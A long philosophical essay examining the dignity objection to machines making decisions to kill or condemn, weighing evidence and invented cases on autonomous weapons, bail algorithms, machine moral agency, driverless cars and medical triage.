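On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Its operators had sent it to a petrol station, where onboard software chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there's no going back* cites a New York Times investigation in which an expert called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with this kind of self-targeting killing civilians. The drone missed the object it had selected and exploded nearby, so it is unclear whether the software's choice of target was at fault. Ukraine has also tested fully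 autonomous systems, against fuel stores and military equipment in Crimea, and its former defence minister said the tests killed no civilians. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses another report of fully autonomous drones in combat, which conflicts with Ukraine's official position.

In November 2026, the evaluation company Vals reported that many general-purpose AI models regularly mistook civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers for military targets in simulated scenarios, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. Many also marked a school in Minab, Iran, as a target, where a strike earlier that year had killed more than 100 children. Anthropic's models did worst and OpenAI's were among the best. These models are not weapons, though, and Anthropic says that today's most advanced systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous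 weapons. To compare machines with people, we would also need to know how human analysts did on the same images.

Project Maven, an American system that helps people find targets, provides evidence closer to real use. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that it reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where harm rose after the US military introduced it in December 2017. This does not prove that Maven caused the rise, since the number of strikes it assisted is secret. Shabibi also describes the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in Barisha, Syria, during which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. A survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, better detection made the outcome worse,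 because the vehicle would have driven on if nobody had seen it. That would count against Arkin's point about sensors, which assumes that seeing more people means attacking fewer of the wrong ones.

Better evidence may be slow to arrive. Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it* reports that the US Department of War, when asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly used AI and killed civilians, said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says it is unclear how far the United States used such tools in Iran. We also cannot simply apply results from advisory software to autonomous weapons. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, notes that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead straight to a lethal attack, whereas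 advisory software gives its output to a person first.

At present, supporters of these weapons cannot show that the weapons have saved lives. But this does not help defenders of the fourth premise much, because they say they would refuse even a machine that had been shown to save lives.

### What judges might have got wrong

Researchers have better data on bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied about 758,000 bail decisions made in New York City from 2008 to 2013. They trained a program on defendants whom judges had released to predict who would miss a court date, the only risk that New York judges were meant to consider. (The paper calls this outcome "crime" for convenience.) Like the Dane County team, they could not see what jailed defendants would have done if released. But cases went to strict or lenient judges more or less by chance,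 so they used the defendants whom lenient judges released as evidence of how similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have behaved.

In their simulation, the program could have cut "crime" by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing "crime". The judges released nearly half of the defendants the program ranked in the riskiest 1%.

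Later results are mixed. The randomised trial in Dane County found no significant improvement when judges saw a risk score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. These findings are compatible because the New York program would have decided cases by itself, whereas the Dane County tool was cruder and only advised judges. The 2018 figures estimate what a machine might have achieved in one city, but no court has produced such gains.

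If the estimate were right, though, refusing the program would harm many of the defendants whom the dignity objection is meant to protect from a machine's judgement. They would be in jail because a human judge misjudged them, and they could reasonably prefer to go home.

### Forty deaths or twenty-five

In war, the objection usually protects some people while putting others at greater risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an army is about to make 1,000 strikes on enemy positions near a town of 10,000 people. Each strike will kill one enemy soldier, whether a human crew or a machine selects him. Human crews would also kill 40 residents by accident, and machines would kill 25. Each resident's risk of death is therefore 0.40% with human crews and 0.25% with machines.

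The machines mistakenly kill 25 people where human crews would have killed 40, so 15 is the net number of lives saved. If the machines make only mistakes that the crews would also have made, all 25 would have died either way, and 15 people survive who would have died. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, almost nobody belongs to both, so about 40 people survive who would have died and about 25 die who would have lived. Machines tend to fail in ways that people do not, so at least some of the 25 would probably have lived if human crews had made the decisions.

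Someone who treats the fourth premise as an absolute constraint sends the human crews, and 40 residents die. They would make the same choice if the machines would have killed four residents, or none. Rosert and Sauer come close to this position when they call handing the decision to kill to algorithms "inhumane and unacceptable under any circumstances". They think the dignity argument has the advantage of holding up better than legal claims against consequentialist challenges, which is true, but only because no number of deaths can count against it.

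Many people accept an absolute prohibition on torture, so such constraints are not absurd in general. But torture is terrible for the person who suffers it, whereas a soldier killed by a machine may die exactly as he would have if a person had fired. An absolutist has to say that killing him by machine is wrong however many lives it would save, even though he may never notice the difference. The absolutist could reply that wrongs nobody notices can still be serious. For example, a surgeon may not take a kidney from an unconscious patient to save someone else, even if the patient would never find out, though in that case the patient is also physically harmed by losing the kidney.

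A constraint with a threshold stops applying when enough lives are at stake. Suppose the threshold is 100 lives. The net saving of 15 is too small, so the army must use human crews near this town. But if it faces seven such towns, the saving is 105 and it may use machines near all of them. A captain who decides about one strike at a time saves an average of only 0.015 lives per decision and will never reach the threshold, but a defence minister choosing weapons for the whole war may reach it easily. Defenders of thresholds can say that only the minister's decision matters, because armies adopt weapons as a matter of policy. But then the constraint would apply in small wars and not in large ones, although it is supposed to protect each soldier in the same way.

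If being killed on a machine's decision is a pro tanto wrong, the army has to weigh that wrong against the lives machines would save. Using machines would then wrong 1,000 soldiers and save a net 15 residents, or about one resident for every 67 soldiers. To refuse the machines at that rate, someone must think that saving a resident's life matters less than having humans attack 67 soldiers who will die either way. I doubt that many people would accept this once they saw the comparison, though they might hesitate if the machines saved only one resident in the whole campaign. The machines' civilian victims may be wronged too, but adding 25 people to the 1,000 hardly changes the rate.

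For someone who sees nothing wrong with a machine deciding to kill, the machines look clearly better, but the 15 lives are not guaranteed. The army may strike more often if the machines are cheap and put none of its own people at risk. At 1,600 strikes, the machines would kill 40 residents, as many as the humans would have, and 600 more soldiers. This is Heyns's worry about the frequency of war, and it gives people who have no interest in dignity a reason to ask how armies will use the weapons.

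### The dignity of the residents

The residents have the same inherent worth as the soldiers. If the army refuses the machines and a human crew kills a woman, her family could say that the army had a weapon that would probably have spared her and didn't use it out of respect for the soldiers it was trying to kill. They might feel that the army had treated her life as if it had little value.

Defenders of refusal who regard dignity as a status can answer that when a careful human crew kills a resident by accident, it takes her life but does not violate her dignity. On this view, the army that uses human crews violates nobody's dignity, while the army that uses machines violates the dignity of at least 1,000 people. This is consistent, but it strangely separates people's dignity from whether they live. If every person has a worth beyond price, we would expect that worth to count strongly against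 exposing her to a danger the army could have avoided.

The law of war already gives civilians a claim of this kind. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to choose means that minimise accidental harm to civilians. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, examines what the duty to verify requires when a machine selects targets. He argues that selection narrows a pool of candidates in several stages, and that even an autonomous weapon does not automate the whole process.

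If he is right, the army may not have to choose between crews and machines, because it could let crews select the targets and let the machine only cancel strikes. Suppose 28 residents would die under that arrangement. Insisting on a human decision would then lead to three additional deaths rather than 15. The benefit might be much smaller in practice, because crews who rely on the machine to catch their mistakes may become careless. But anyone estimating how many deaths refusal would cause should compare the machine with the best arrangement that keeps a human decision, not with tired crews working alone.

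Our intuitions about the residents may also be unreliable. *What I don't know can hurt you*, which reports five studies with 2,204 participants, found that people tend to accept a bombing more readily when the bystander it will kill is unidentified. Nobody can ever identify the people whom a more accurate machine would have saved. Discussions like this one describe the soldier on a hillside but give only a percentage for the residents, which may make his complaint seem stronger than theirs.

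### Killing and letting die

People who obey a moral constraint often defend themselves by saying that they did not cause the deaths that followed. Most of us think killing someone is worse than letting someone die. In 2006 the German Constitutional Court could forbid the state to kill the passengers of a hijacked plane partly because the hijackers, not the state, would kill the people on the ground.

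In the town, the army does all the killing. If it refuses the machines, its crews kill 40 people instead of its machines killing 25, so it cannot say that it merely let the other 15 die. It could avoid killing any residents by calling off the strikes, and an absolutist who finds both options intolerable should probably recommend that. But if the strikes are holding back an enemy that massacres the towns it captures, calling them off would also lead to deaths, although the enemy would do the killing.

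The distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it gives a stronger defense to people who are further from the fighting. A government that supports a worldwide ban, or an engineer who declines to build the weapons, has at most failed to prevent the deaths of civilians whom foreign crews later hit. In bail cases, a court that releases a man who then commits murder has not killed anybody, but a court that jails a harmless man harms him directly. The distinction therefore counts against refusing a program that would let the court jail fewer people.

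Defenders of refusal might appeal instead to the difference between intending deaths and foreseeing them. The army intends to kill only the soldiers, which may explain why the constraint protects them in particular. But it intends to kill the same soldiers whichever means it uses. When it uses machines, it does not intend any indignity to them but only foresees it, as it foresees the civilian deaths.

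### Asking the residents first

Before the campaign begins, nobody knows who will die, and the machines reduce everyone's risk by the same amount. If the residents care mainly about surviving, all of them have reason to choose the machines, including those whom a machine will later kill but a human crew would not have. A vaccine may likewise save many people and kill a few who would never have caught the disease. We do not usually think the doctors wronged those few if vaccination was the safer choice for each of them beforehand.

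Sparrow objected to counting such preferences because people who must choose between two threats do not really consent. They certainly do not consent to the strikes, but their preferences still matter. A hostage who asks her kidnapper to tie her hands in front rather than behind has not agreed to the kidnapping, and ignoring her request for the sake of her own dignity would be an extra wrong.

In practice, some residents may disagree. A court could offer each defendant a choice, but if 300 residents would rather face the higher risk from human decisions than die by a machine's decision, the army cannot carry out separate strikes for them. Outvoting them would not mean they had consented.

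Some people also think that nobody can waive their dignity. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a mayor's ban on dwarf-throwing, a bar entertainment, although Manuel Wackenheim, who was thrown by customers, wanted to keep his job. The court treated respect for human dignity as part of public order. By the same reasoning, an army could ignore the residents' preference. But Wackenheim lost only his job, and it would be much harsher to tell a mother that she and her children must run a higher risk of death because otherwise they might die in an undignified way.

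However, the residents can waive only their own complaints, and the objection is mainly about the soldiers. An absolutist could accept that everyone in the town would choose the machines and still deny that the residents had the right to make that choice.

### Whether a soldier may insist on a human attacker

A patient may insist on a human surgeon even if a robot makes fewer mistakes, because she is risking her own life. But if the soldier on the hillside could demand a human attacker, strangers in the town would bear the risk, with an average of 0.015 extra deaths for each soldier who made the demand.

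The law already requires soldiers to accept danger for the sake of civilians. They have to distinguish themselves from civilians when they attack, usually by wearing uniforms, which makes them easier to shoot. Commanders must, as far as they can, avoid placing military positions in or near crowded areas, even though the houses there might protect their troops. If a soldier has to accept a greater chance of dying so that civilians may live, it is hard to see why he may refuse a less dignified death that would also spare civilians. He might not want to refuse it, especially if his own family is among those civilians.

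But some rules of war do protect soldiers even when this may endanger civilians. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use tear gas as a method of warfare, even where it might drive fighters out of a building full of civilians without killing anyone. The United States has long reserved the right to use it when an enemy hides behind civilians, because this could save lives. Most other states reject that exception. This is probably the best precedent for refusing a machine that would save lives, since states accept that some civilians may die so that a whole class of weapons stays out of war. However, the usual reason for the rule is fear that using tear gas would lead to the use of deadlier gases, not that tear gas insults the fighters. Someone could similarly defend a ban on autonomous weapons by arguing that armies would not stop at the accurate ones. That argument rests on a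 prediction about what armies will do, which might well be true, and it does not need the fourth premise.

### What refusal commits its defenders to

People who would send the human crews have to accept that their own side will kill 15 more residents, and that the residents would probably have chosen the machine. If their constraint is absolute, they must also refuse a machine that would spare all 40. They cannot justify this by citing the drone in Zaporizhzhia or the tests by Vals, because those are reasons to refuse inaccurate machines.

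They can reduce deaths and still leave the decision to a person by training the crews better, letting software cancel strikes, and calling off the most dangerous attacks. If this brought the crews' total down to 25, refusing the machine would cause no extra deaths. It would still cause some where a person has no time to decide or there is no working radio link, and these are among the situations where armies most want autonomous weapons.

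Proponents of the dignity objection also need to explain why a wrong that the soldier may never notice matters more than a resident's life. Rosert and Sauer say that machines strip people of "their right to be recognized as humans in death", and that the effect on a society that no longer concerns itself with killing matters even more. The first answer doesn't show that avoiding this wrong is worth the residents' lives. The second could justify accepting some deaths if machine killing makes a society more callous and therefore more dangerous, but how many depends on the size of that effect.

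Defenders who cannot accept this can treat the wrong as one that other considerations can outweigh (a pro tanto wrong). They would then have to give up the absolute prohibition that Heyns wanted, and in the invented town they should probably send the machines.

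## Whether the objection ends if AI systems become moral agents

The machines in the invented town were more accurate than the human crews, but they understood nothing about what they were doing. Suppose engineers built a weapon that knew what a death was, could weigh moral reasons and could refuse an order because of them. Defenders of the dignity objection would then have to say whether they still objected to it.

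Heyns thought this could never happen, although he admitted, in a passage that Haiden quotes in *Non-conscious on conscious violence* (2025), that some humans also fail to understand the importance of life. Sharkey is more guarded and only doubts that it will ever be possible. She thinks a weapon could comply with the law of war only if it became a moral agent, with empathic concern for people and a real understanding of how they behave. If she is right, armies will never face the choice about the town, because no machine could fight lawfully there without being a moral agent. Heller would disagree, since he thinks the law mostly depends on what people visibly do.

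### Four accounts of moral agency

People who argue about whether machines can be moral agents often mean different things by the term. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, define it broadly. An agent must respond to its surroundings, be able to change its state without being prompted, and be able to change the rules by which it does so. They then set a threshold on chosen observable features of its behaviour, and count the agent as morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. The agent does not need free will, mental states or responsibility, so animals and organisations can qualify too.

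On this account, a weapon that learns could already be a moral agent. If the threshold were never firing at a civilian, a weapon that met it would be morally good. The weapon that kills the soldier on the hillside may be good in this sense, but that would not answer any complaint he has. Engineers may find the definition useful for monitoring a system, but it leaves out the capacities the dignity objection is about.

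Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that moral agency requires sentience, meaning at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. She imagines moral zombies, which give to charity or betray their friends exactly as we do but feel nothing. They can do good and harm, as a hurricane can, but in her view they cannot act for moral reasons because nothing matters to them. A robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction, since it does not know what aching arms feel like. She thinks algorithms resemble these zombies in the tasks they perform.

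Véliz's 2021 claim that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons, looks less convincing now. People argue with language models in ordinary English and often change what the models do. Véliz could reply that an argument is just another input to a system that does not care about it. Her case would then depend entirely on the link between feeling and understanding, which may be weaker than she thinks. People born unable to feel physical pain can still understand why it is wrong to burn somebody. They suffer in other ways, so they are not counterexamples, but they show that someone can understand a harm without having felt it.

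In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List compares AI systems with organisations. A company has no feelings of its own, but we hold it responsible if it poisons a river. List tentatively concludes that an AI system could also be a responsible moral agent under certain conditions. He thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they function as moral agents or somebody else has taken on the liability.

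A group's judgement can differ from the judgement of most of its members. Suppose three judges must decide whether a man struck the victim and whether he was sane at the time. He is guilty only if both are true. The first judge says yes to both. The second thinks he struck the victim but was insane, and the third thinks he was sane but did not do it. If the court votes on each question separately, it answers yes to both by two votes to one and convicts him, although two of the three judges think he is not guilty.

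But each of those judges knows what it means to be convicted. The comparison with groups supports the view that an entity can be responsible without having feelings of its own. It gives less support to the idea that a decision can respect a person when nobody who makes it feels anything.

Even a machine with feelings might not satisfy Sparrow. *Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) describes a man called Adam whose father is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If treatment continues, his father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps soundly. Sparrow thinks this is foolish, although it would be sensible to let an app calculate a mortgage. A moral dilemma belongs to the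 person who faces it, unlike a sum, which anyone can do for someone else. If Adam comes to regret the choice, he will regret his own decision, not the app's reasoning. BioEdge (2025) summarises the argument as being that a machine could mimic a son's behaviour but could never act from a son's perspective.

This is more convincing about families than about courts. It matters that Adam is the patient's son, but the robber's sentence should not depend on who judges him. Adam also hands over a decision that is his to make, whereas a machine judge assigned to a case from the start would not take over anyone else's dilemma. Sparrow could answer that nothing can be a dilemma for a being that has no life of its own and cannot feel remorse. He also holds that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. That may be why a human judge's rebuke would hurt more than a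 machine's, but it is not clear that defendants have a right to a rebuke that hurts.

### Whether anyone could tell

Something like Adam's app now exists. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues had Americans rate moral advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. This does not rebut Sparrow's objection, because he already assumed that the app's advice was as good as a panel of experts would give. Good advice is also weak evidence of moral agency when it comes from a system trained on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong.

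Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) ran a more revealing test in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, changing questions in ways that should make no moral difference. Most of the models they tested were biased towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the same dilemma. A model responding to the moral reasons would have given the same advice both times. Newer models may be more consistent, and inconsistency does not prove that moral agency is absent, since the fifty federal judges who disagreed widely about identical files were all moral agents.

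Testers could also check whether a system notices a morally important fact that nobody has pointed out, or whether it sticks to its judgement when its instructions conflict with it. Véliz adds the capacity to assess whether one's goal is worth pursuing, which she thinks algorithms lack. A system that passed many such tests in unfamiliar situations would have a fair claim to be a moral agent on an account like List's.

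These tests cannot show that a machine is a moral agent on Véliz's account, because her moral zombies would pass all of them. She places the burden of proof on anyone who says that algorithms feel, and thinks a sentient machine would probably need a body like ours. Without an agreed test for machine sentience, people who accept her account cannot certify a language model as a moral agent, however well it behaves. An army or a court that claimed to have a moral machine would be asking the people it judged to trust a claim nobody could verify.

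### What a moral machine would satisfy

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, assumes that developers have solved the problem. The machines Semler imagines recognise what matters morally in a situation and act on it, but have no experiences or felt emotions. Véliz thinks such agents are impossible. The table compares one with a machine that can also feel.

| Respect condition | A moral agent without feelings | A moral agent with feelings |
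|---|---|---|
| Nobody treats the person as an object | Disputed, since it responds to reasons that apply only to persons but has no inner life of its own | Met |
| Whoever decides understands what a life is worth | Met if reasoning is enough for understanding | Met |
| Whoever decides acts for the right reasons | Met | Met |
| Killing remains a relation between persons | Met only if a person need not be conscious | Met, unless both must be human |
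| The person has some hope of mercy | It can spare him for a reason but not out of pity | Met if it is free to hold fire |
| Somebody deliberates about the particular case | Met | Met |
| Somebody takes on the death as a moral cost | It can accept responsibility but cannot feel the burden | Met |
| A judge hears the defendant and answers for the verdict | It can listen and give reasons, but punishing it would not hurt it | Met if someone can hold it to account |

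The objection has little force against the machine with feelings, and the argument by Purves, Jenkins and Strawser that machines cannot act for the right reasons would no longer apply. The machine without feelings is the harder case. Semler argues that in some cases it is wrong to let such a machine decide, even if a human would not decide any better. A moral agent without consciousness is not a moral patient, a being to whom others owe duties, and has at most a functional equivalent of emotion. Semler thinks these differences matter when a decision involves a relationship or certain kinds of responsibility, and so rejects the view that we should not care which kind of moral agent decides, just as a patient has no reason to prefer one of two equally good doctors.

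Haiden also thinks the dignity objection is really about consciousness. He writes that a machine might go to great lengths to preserve human life, but the human would still be an object it took an interest in preserving. He says that sending such a machine to kill someone is like a newspaper sending a critic who cannot appreciate music to review a piano recital. Even if the critic does her best, the pianist has some reason to feel slighted. But Haiden is not sure the slight is unavoidable, because the pianist might be glad to have a well-known reviewer who could help his career.

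The comparison is weaker than it looks, because appreciating music is a large part of a critic's job, while appreciating the enemy is less obviously part of a soldier's. A judge is more like the critic, since a defendant wants someone to understand what he says about his life. Haiden also doubts that a person pleading for his life cares much whether the listener is conscious. A machine built to preserve life would stop when he threw down his weapon, whereas human captors might torture or kill him, so surrendering to the machine might be less degrading.

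Even a machine with feelings might not share our vulnerability or belong to a human community. It might also fail the role-reversal test for judges, because although a state could put a moral machine on trial, six years in prison would mean little to one that expected to run for centuries.

### Morality and mortality

In his 2013 report to the United Nations, Heyns wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should therefore not have power over human life and death. He added that this was one of the reasons for banning landmines. Landmines lack both, as does every weapon in use today, so Heyns did not need to say which of the two mattered. That question would arise with a moral agent that its owners could restore from a backup, because it would have morality but not mortality.

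Mortality alone does not qualify a decision-maker, since a guard dog is mortal and should not be allowed to decide who dies. The remaining question is whether a decision-maker that has the moral capacities must also be mortal.

One reason to think the objection would end is Asaro's view that people learn the value of life partly from being mortal. On this view, mortality matters because it leads to understanding. If a machine came to understand death another way, such as by caring about people and outliving them, it would not need to be mortal itself.

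Mortality does not seem necessary for making these decisions fairly, although some may also find it unfair for a being that cannot die to impose death on others. A judge who passes a death sentence does not risk her own life, and neither does a drone pilot. Both will die eventually, but it is hard to see how this benefits the people they condemn or kill. If a medical treatment made a judge immune to ageing and disease, she would not have to resign. Engineers could also easily meet a requirement that the machine be mortal, by building it without a backup and setting it to shut down permanently after eighty years, but this would not reassure anyone who had objected to the machine before.

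The objection therefore seems to depend mostly on machines lacking the capacity for morality. This supports its defenders as long as machines do lack it, but machines might acquire it.

### An extraterrestrial, a sociopath and a mercenary

We can separate the remaining conditions by imagining deciders who meet some of them and fail others.

Suppose an extraterrestrial settles on Earth. Her species lives for thousands of years and has feelings as rich as ours. She studies our law, becomes a judge, listens patiently to the robber and sentences him to six years, giving reasons that he can appeal against. She will never be in his position. Still, it is difficult to explain why her not being human would by itself wrong him, without relying on the kind of speciesism that Pop suspected. Haiden applies the same thought to victims. He thinks opponents of autonomous weapons would also object to using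 them against extraterrestrials as conscious as we are.

The robber might complain that an outsider has no business judging him, but he could say the same about a human foreigner. In 1993 judges in London who did not live under Jamaican law spared Earl Pratt and Ivan Morgan, two Jamaican prisoners who had been under sentence of death for about fourteen years. Many Jamaicans have objected to leaving final appeals to a court in London, and they have a serious argument about self-government. But their complaint is about who has the authority to judge, and a country can answer it by choosing to appoint foreign judges. If membership of the community matters for that reason, a country could also choose to appoint a machine.

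Suppose that the extraterrestrial reasons about morality as well as any human but has never felt anything. Many people will be less sure that she should sentence the robber. Since only her feelings have changed, their doubt cannot be about her species. Their doubt supports the view that consciousness matters, although some of it may come from a suspicion that a being without feelings would eventually do something monstrous.

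The human sociopath fails in the opposite way, because he belongs to the community, could stand trial himself and will die like everyone else, but sees no moral reason to be fair. He passes the right sentences only because he wants a promotion. A defendant would have good reason to prefer the extraterrestrial with feelings, even if both judges would give him six years. This suggests that being human is neither necessary nor sufficient for a dignified decision. However, courts do not examine a judge's conscience. If the robber found out that his judge had felt nothing, he would be unlikely to win an appeal unless he could show bias or a mistake. The law either gives him no right to a judge with a conscience or assumes that his judge has one.

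The case of a foreign mercenary tests the same conditions in war. He understands what a death is and could hold his fire, but he shoots the soldier on the hillside for pay. He belongs to neither side and does not act for the reasons of the community he fights for. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions denies mercenaries the right to be combatants or prisoners of war, but it contains no claim that being shot by one is degrading. On the theory of Skerker and colleagues, the soldier might still have a complaint, because he gave up his right against attack only to enemies who are protecting their own country. But if his complaint against a moral machine were no stronger than his complaint against a mercenary, it would not justify a special ban on machines.

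### The dignity of the machine

If a machine were a moral agent, people might wrong it by sending it to war. White's *Autonomous Reboot* explains that Ryan Tonkens raised a general form of this problem in 2009. For Kant, a moral agent is rational and free. Tonkens argues that engineers who built such a machine would violate Kant's own principle, because they would have made a being with ends of its own merely as a means to theirs. The machine would have dignity, and everyone would have to respect it as an equal member of the moral community, with rights like ours. Tonkens thinks we should refuse machines that status by default, and that anyone who wants to grant it must give reasons.

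The problem is especially acute for weapons. White reports Tonkens's view that an ideal military robot "could not withhold gunfire when it is given sound orders to open fire". Such a robot is not free, so it is not a moral agent in Kant's sense. It also cannot show mercy. A robot free to refuse might satisfy Heyns's demand for a killer who can relent, but the army could no longer rely on it to obey.

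That freedom would also let a machine choose to do wrong, even if engineers left out fear and anger, as Arkin wanted. *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* argues that a genuine moral agent must be able to act immorally, because Kant's moral law can appear as an "ought" only to a being that might disobey it. The paper concludes that we cannot morally want robots to be genuine moral agents and should want only robots that simulate moral behaviour.

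White accepts that Kantian machines would have to be free to do wrong but rejects Tonkens's conclusion that Kantian ethics forbids creating them. He argues that the right kinds of machine should have rights, and that Kantian ethics requires us to create fully autonomous moral agents. It is easier to accept that a machine with moral agency would have rights than that anyone has a duty to create it. Parents do not wrong a child merely by having her for their own reasons, provided they also treat her as a person. Engineers could perhaps defend creating a moral agent in the same way, but not if they built it in order to send it to kill.

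Ordinary autonomous weapons might relieve Kant's worry that standing armies use men as mere machines. A weapon that was a moral agent would bring the worry back, because the state would be using a person almost literally as a machine. A conscript at least had a life before the army called him up, and usually hopes to return to it.

Engineers might design the machine to enjoy its work. It would then agree to fight, but its makers would have chosen the desires that led it to agree. If people raised a child from birth to want to be a soldier, the fact that she later volunteered would not excuse them. A better arrangement would let the machine leave the army and do something else, though few governments would pay for a weapon on those terms. If the machine has dignity, that also weakens Arkin's point that a robot can hold fire because it need not protect itself. This is a clear advantage if losing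 a robot costs only money, but if the robot is a person, its commander is asking it to risk its life to spare a stranger.

Not everyone thinks moral agency would give a machine dignity. Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, notes that many philosophers tie moral status to experiences that feel good or bad, some tie it to consciousness in general, and few think moral status is possible without consciousness. On the first two views, the unfeeling agent that Semler describes could make moral decisions but could not be wronged. A machine with moral judgement and no rights would be convenient for an army, but it is also the machine that does worse in the table.

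Opponents of autonomous weapons who follow Kant cannot easily deny that a machine has dignity if it is a moral agent. They say a soldier has dignity because he is a rational being who can set his own ends and act morally. If so, any machine that can do the same also has dignity, whether or not it feels anything. They could base dignity on consciousness instead, as Haiden recommends, but they would then give up Kant's account of why persons have dignity.

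One could also try to avoid the problem by making sure that no machine becomes a moral agent. Benossi and Bernecker argue in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics* that robots cannot meet Kant's standards for moral agency, and that preventing them from becoming moral persons is permissible because the intention is consistent with respect for human life and its rational nature. This seems right before a machine exists, since nobody is wronged by never being built. It is much harder to justify once engineers have a system that may already be a moral agent and are deciding whether to remove its capacity to refuse. If they mistake a tool for a moral agent, they may give the power to kill to something that does not understand death, but if they mistake a moral agent for a tool, they may be forcing a person to kill.

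## How far the objection reaches beyond weapons and courts

Many people already trust their lives to a machine that does not understand death. An implanted defibrillator sits under the skin, with a wire leading into the heart, and monitors every beat. If the lower chambers start to quiver and stop pumping blood, the patient loses consciousness within seconds and dies within minutes, so the device delivers a shock without a doctor's approval. It sometimes misreads a harmless fast rhythm and shocks a patient who is awake. Patients complain about those mistakes, but few people, if any, think that a correct shock violates the patient's dignity.

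An automatic defibrillator meets hardly any of the proposed respect conditions. It does not know what a life is worth, acts for no reasons and cannot hear the patient. The second premise of the dignity argument does not cover it, because that premise applies only to decisions to kill or condemn, but defenders still have to explain why the premise should be limited to those decisions. The patient's consent cannot explain this limit, because fully automatic defibrillators in public places shock strangers who have collapsed and cannot consent. Defenders also cannot argue that the patient would die waiting for a doctor, because they think the objection holds even when lives are at stake.

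The objection might plausibly be limited in three ways. It might apply only to decisions that aim to harm someone (the harm limit), only to decisions that nobody can undo (the irreversibility limit), or only to decisions that judge what a person deserves or is like (the judgement limit). The defibrillator is meant to help its patient and judges nobody, so the harm and judgement limits both exclude it. The irreversibility limit does not, because the patient dies if the device wrongly withholds a shock.

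### Cars that cannot avoid a crash

A driverless car may also have to act in a way that kills someone. In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission on automated driving, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The commission published its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, in 2017. Under its twenty rules, states should license such cars only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers. When a car cannot avoid an accident, it must damage property or hurt animals if this prevents injury to people. It may not choose between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition.

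In TUM's interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, bases the ban on sorting people on the inviolability of human dignity. Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving also forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics. The commission prepared the ground for that act, according to *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. But this appeal to dignity concerns the content of the rule, whether a person or a machine applies it, so a human driver who steered at a man because he was old would wrong him in the same way.

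The commission comes closer to the dignity objection when it imagines a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver could go over the cliff or risk killing the children. In a highly automated car, a programmer or a learning system has made that choice in advance. The commission says this choice might be ethically correct but would still be an "external decision", and that people who left such choices to machines would no longer be autonomous in matters of life and death.

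This is a complaint on behalf of the driver, because somebody else has decided whether he will sacrifice himself. The children don't have this complaint, since they never had a say in what an approaching driver would do. A passenger in a driverless taxi doesn't have it either, because a human taxi driver would have made the decision for her.

The commission's rules also had to comply with the 2006 judgment on hijacked aircraft, which forbade the state to sacrifice innocent passengers to save others. The commission thought a manufacturer could program cars to minimise the number of victims if this reduced every road user's risk equally, because nobody would know in advance who would be hit. Suppose a car must hit either one pedestrian or a group of three, and each of four people is equally likely to be the one walking alone. Each person has a 25% chance of being hit if the car spares the group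 and a 75% chance if it spares the lone pedestrian, so all four would choose a rule that spares the group. In real traffic, however, some people usually walk alone and others usually walk with their families, so the rule rarely benefits everyone equally.

The commission did not conclude that one life can be offset against several. It classed every killing by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong, and compared such deaths to those caused by an airbag that inflates improperly, for which the manufacturer is not liable if it has taken every reasonable step to make the device safe. The members could not fully agree about cases where several people are already in danger and the car can affect only how many of them die.

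Even so, they accepted the cars. They wanted the vehicle to keep control in an emergency if there was no time to hand over to the driver, which meant a machine would act alone just when lives were most at risk. Under the harm limit, someone who takes dignity seriously can approve of this because the car is not meant to hit anybody. The irreversibility limit would count against a car that brakes by itself.

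### Diagnoses, kidneys and ventilators

Hospitals use triage to decide whom to treat first when they cannot treat everyone at once. If software assigns the last ventilator to one patient, the purpose is not to harm the others, but some of them may die.

Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Medical AI and human dignity*, examined whether patients would feel differently about medical decisions if a machine made them. They asked North American adults to imagine being a patient in short scenarios where either a human professional or an "AI healthcare app" made the decision. In some, the decider diagnosed or missed an anxiety disorder, an eye disease or skin cancer. In others, it gave or refused the patient a kidney or a ventilator. There were twenty scenarios in all, and each of the 478 participants who passed the attention checks completed two or three.

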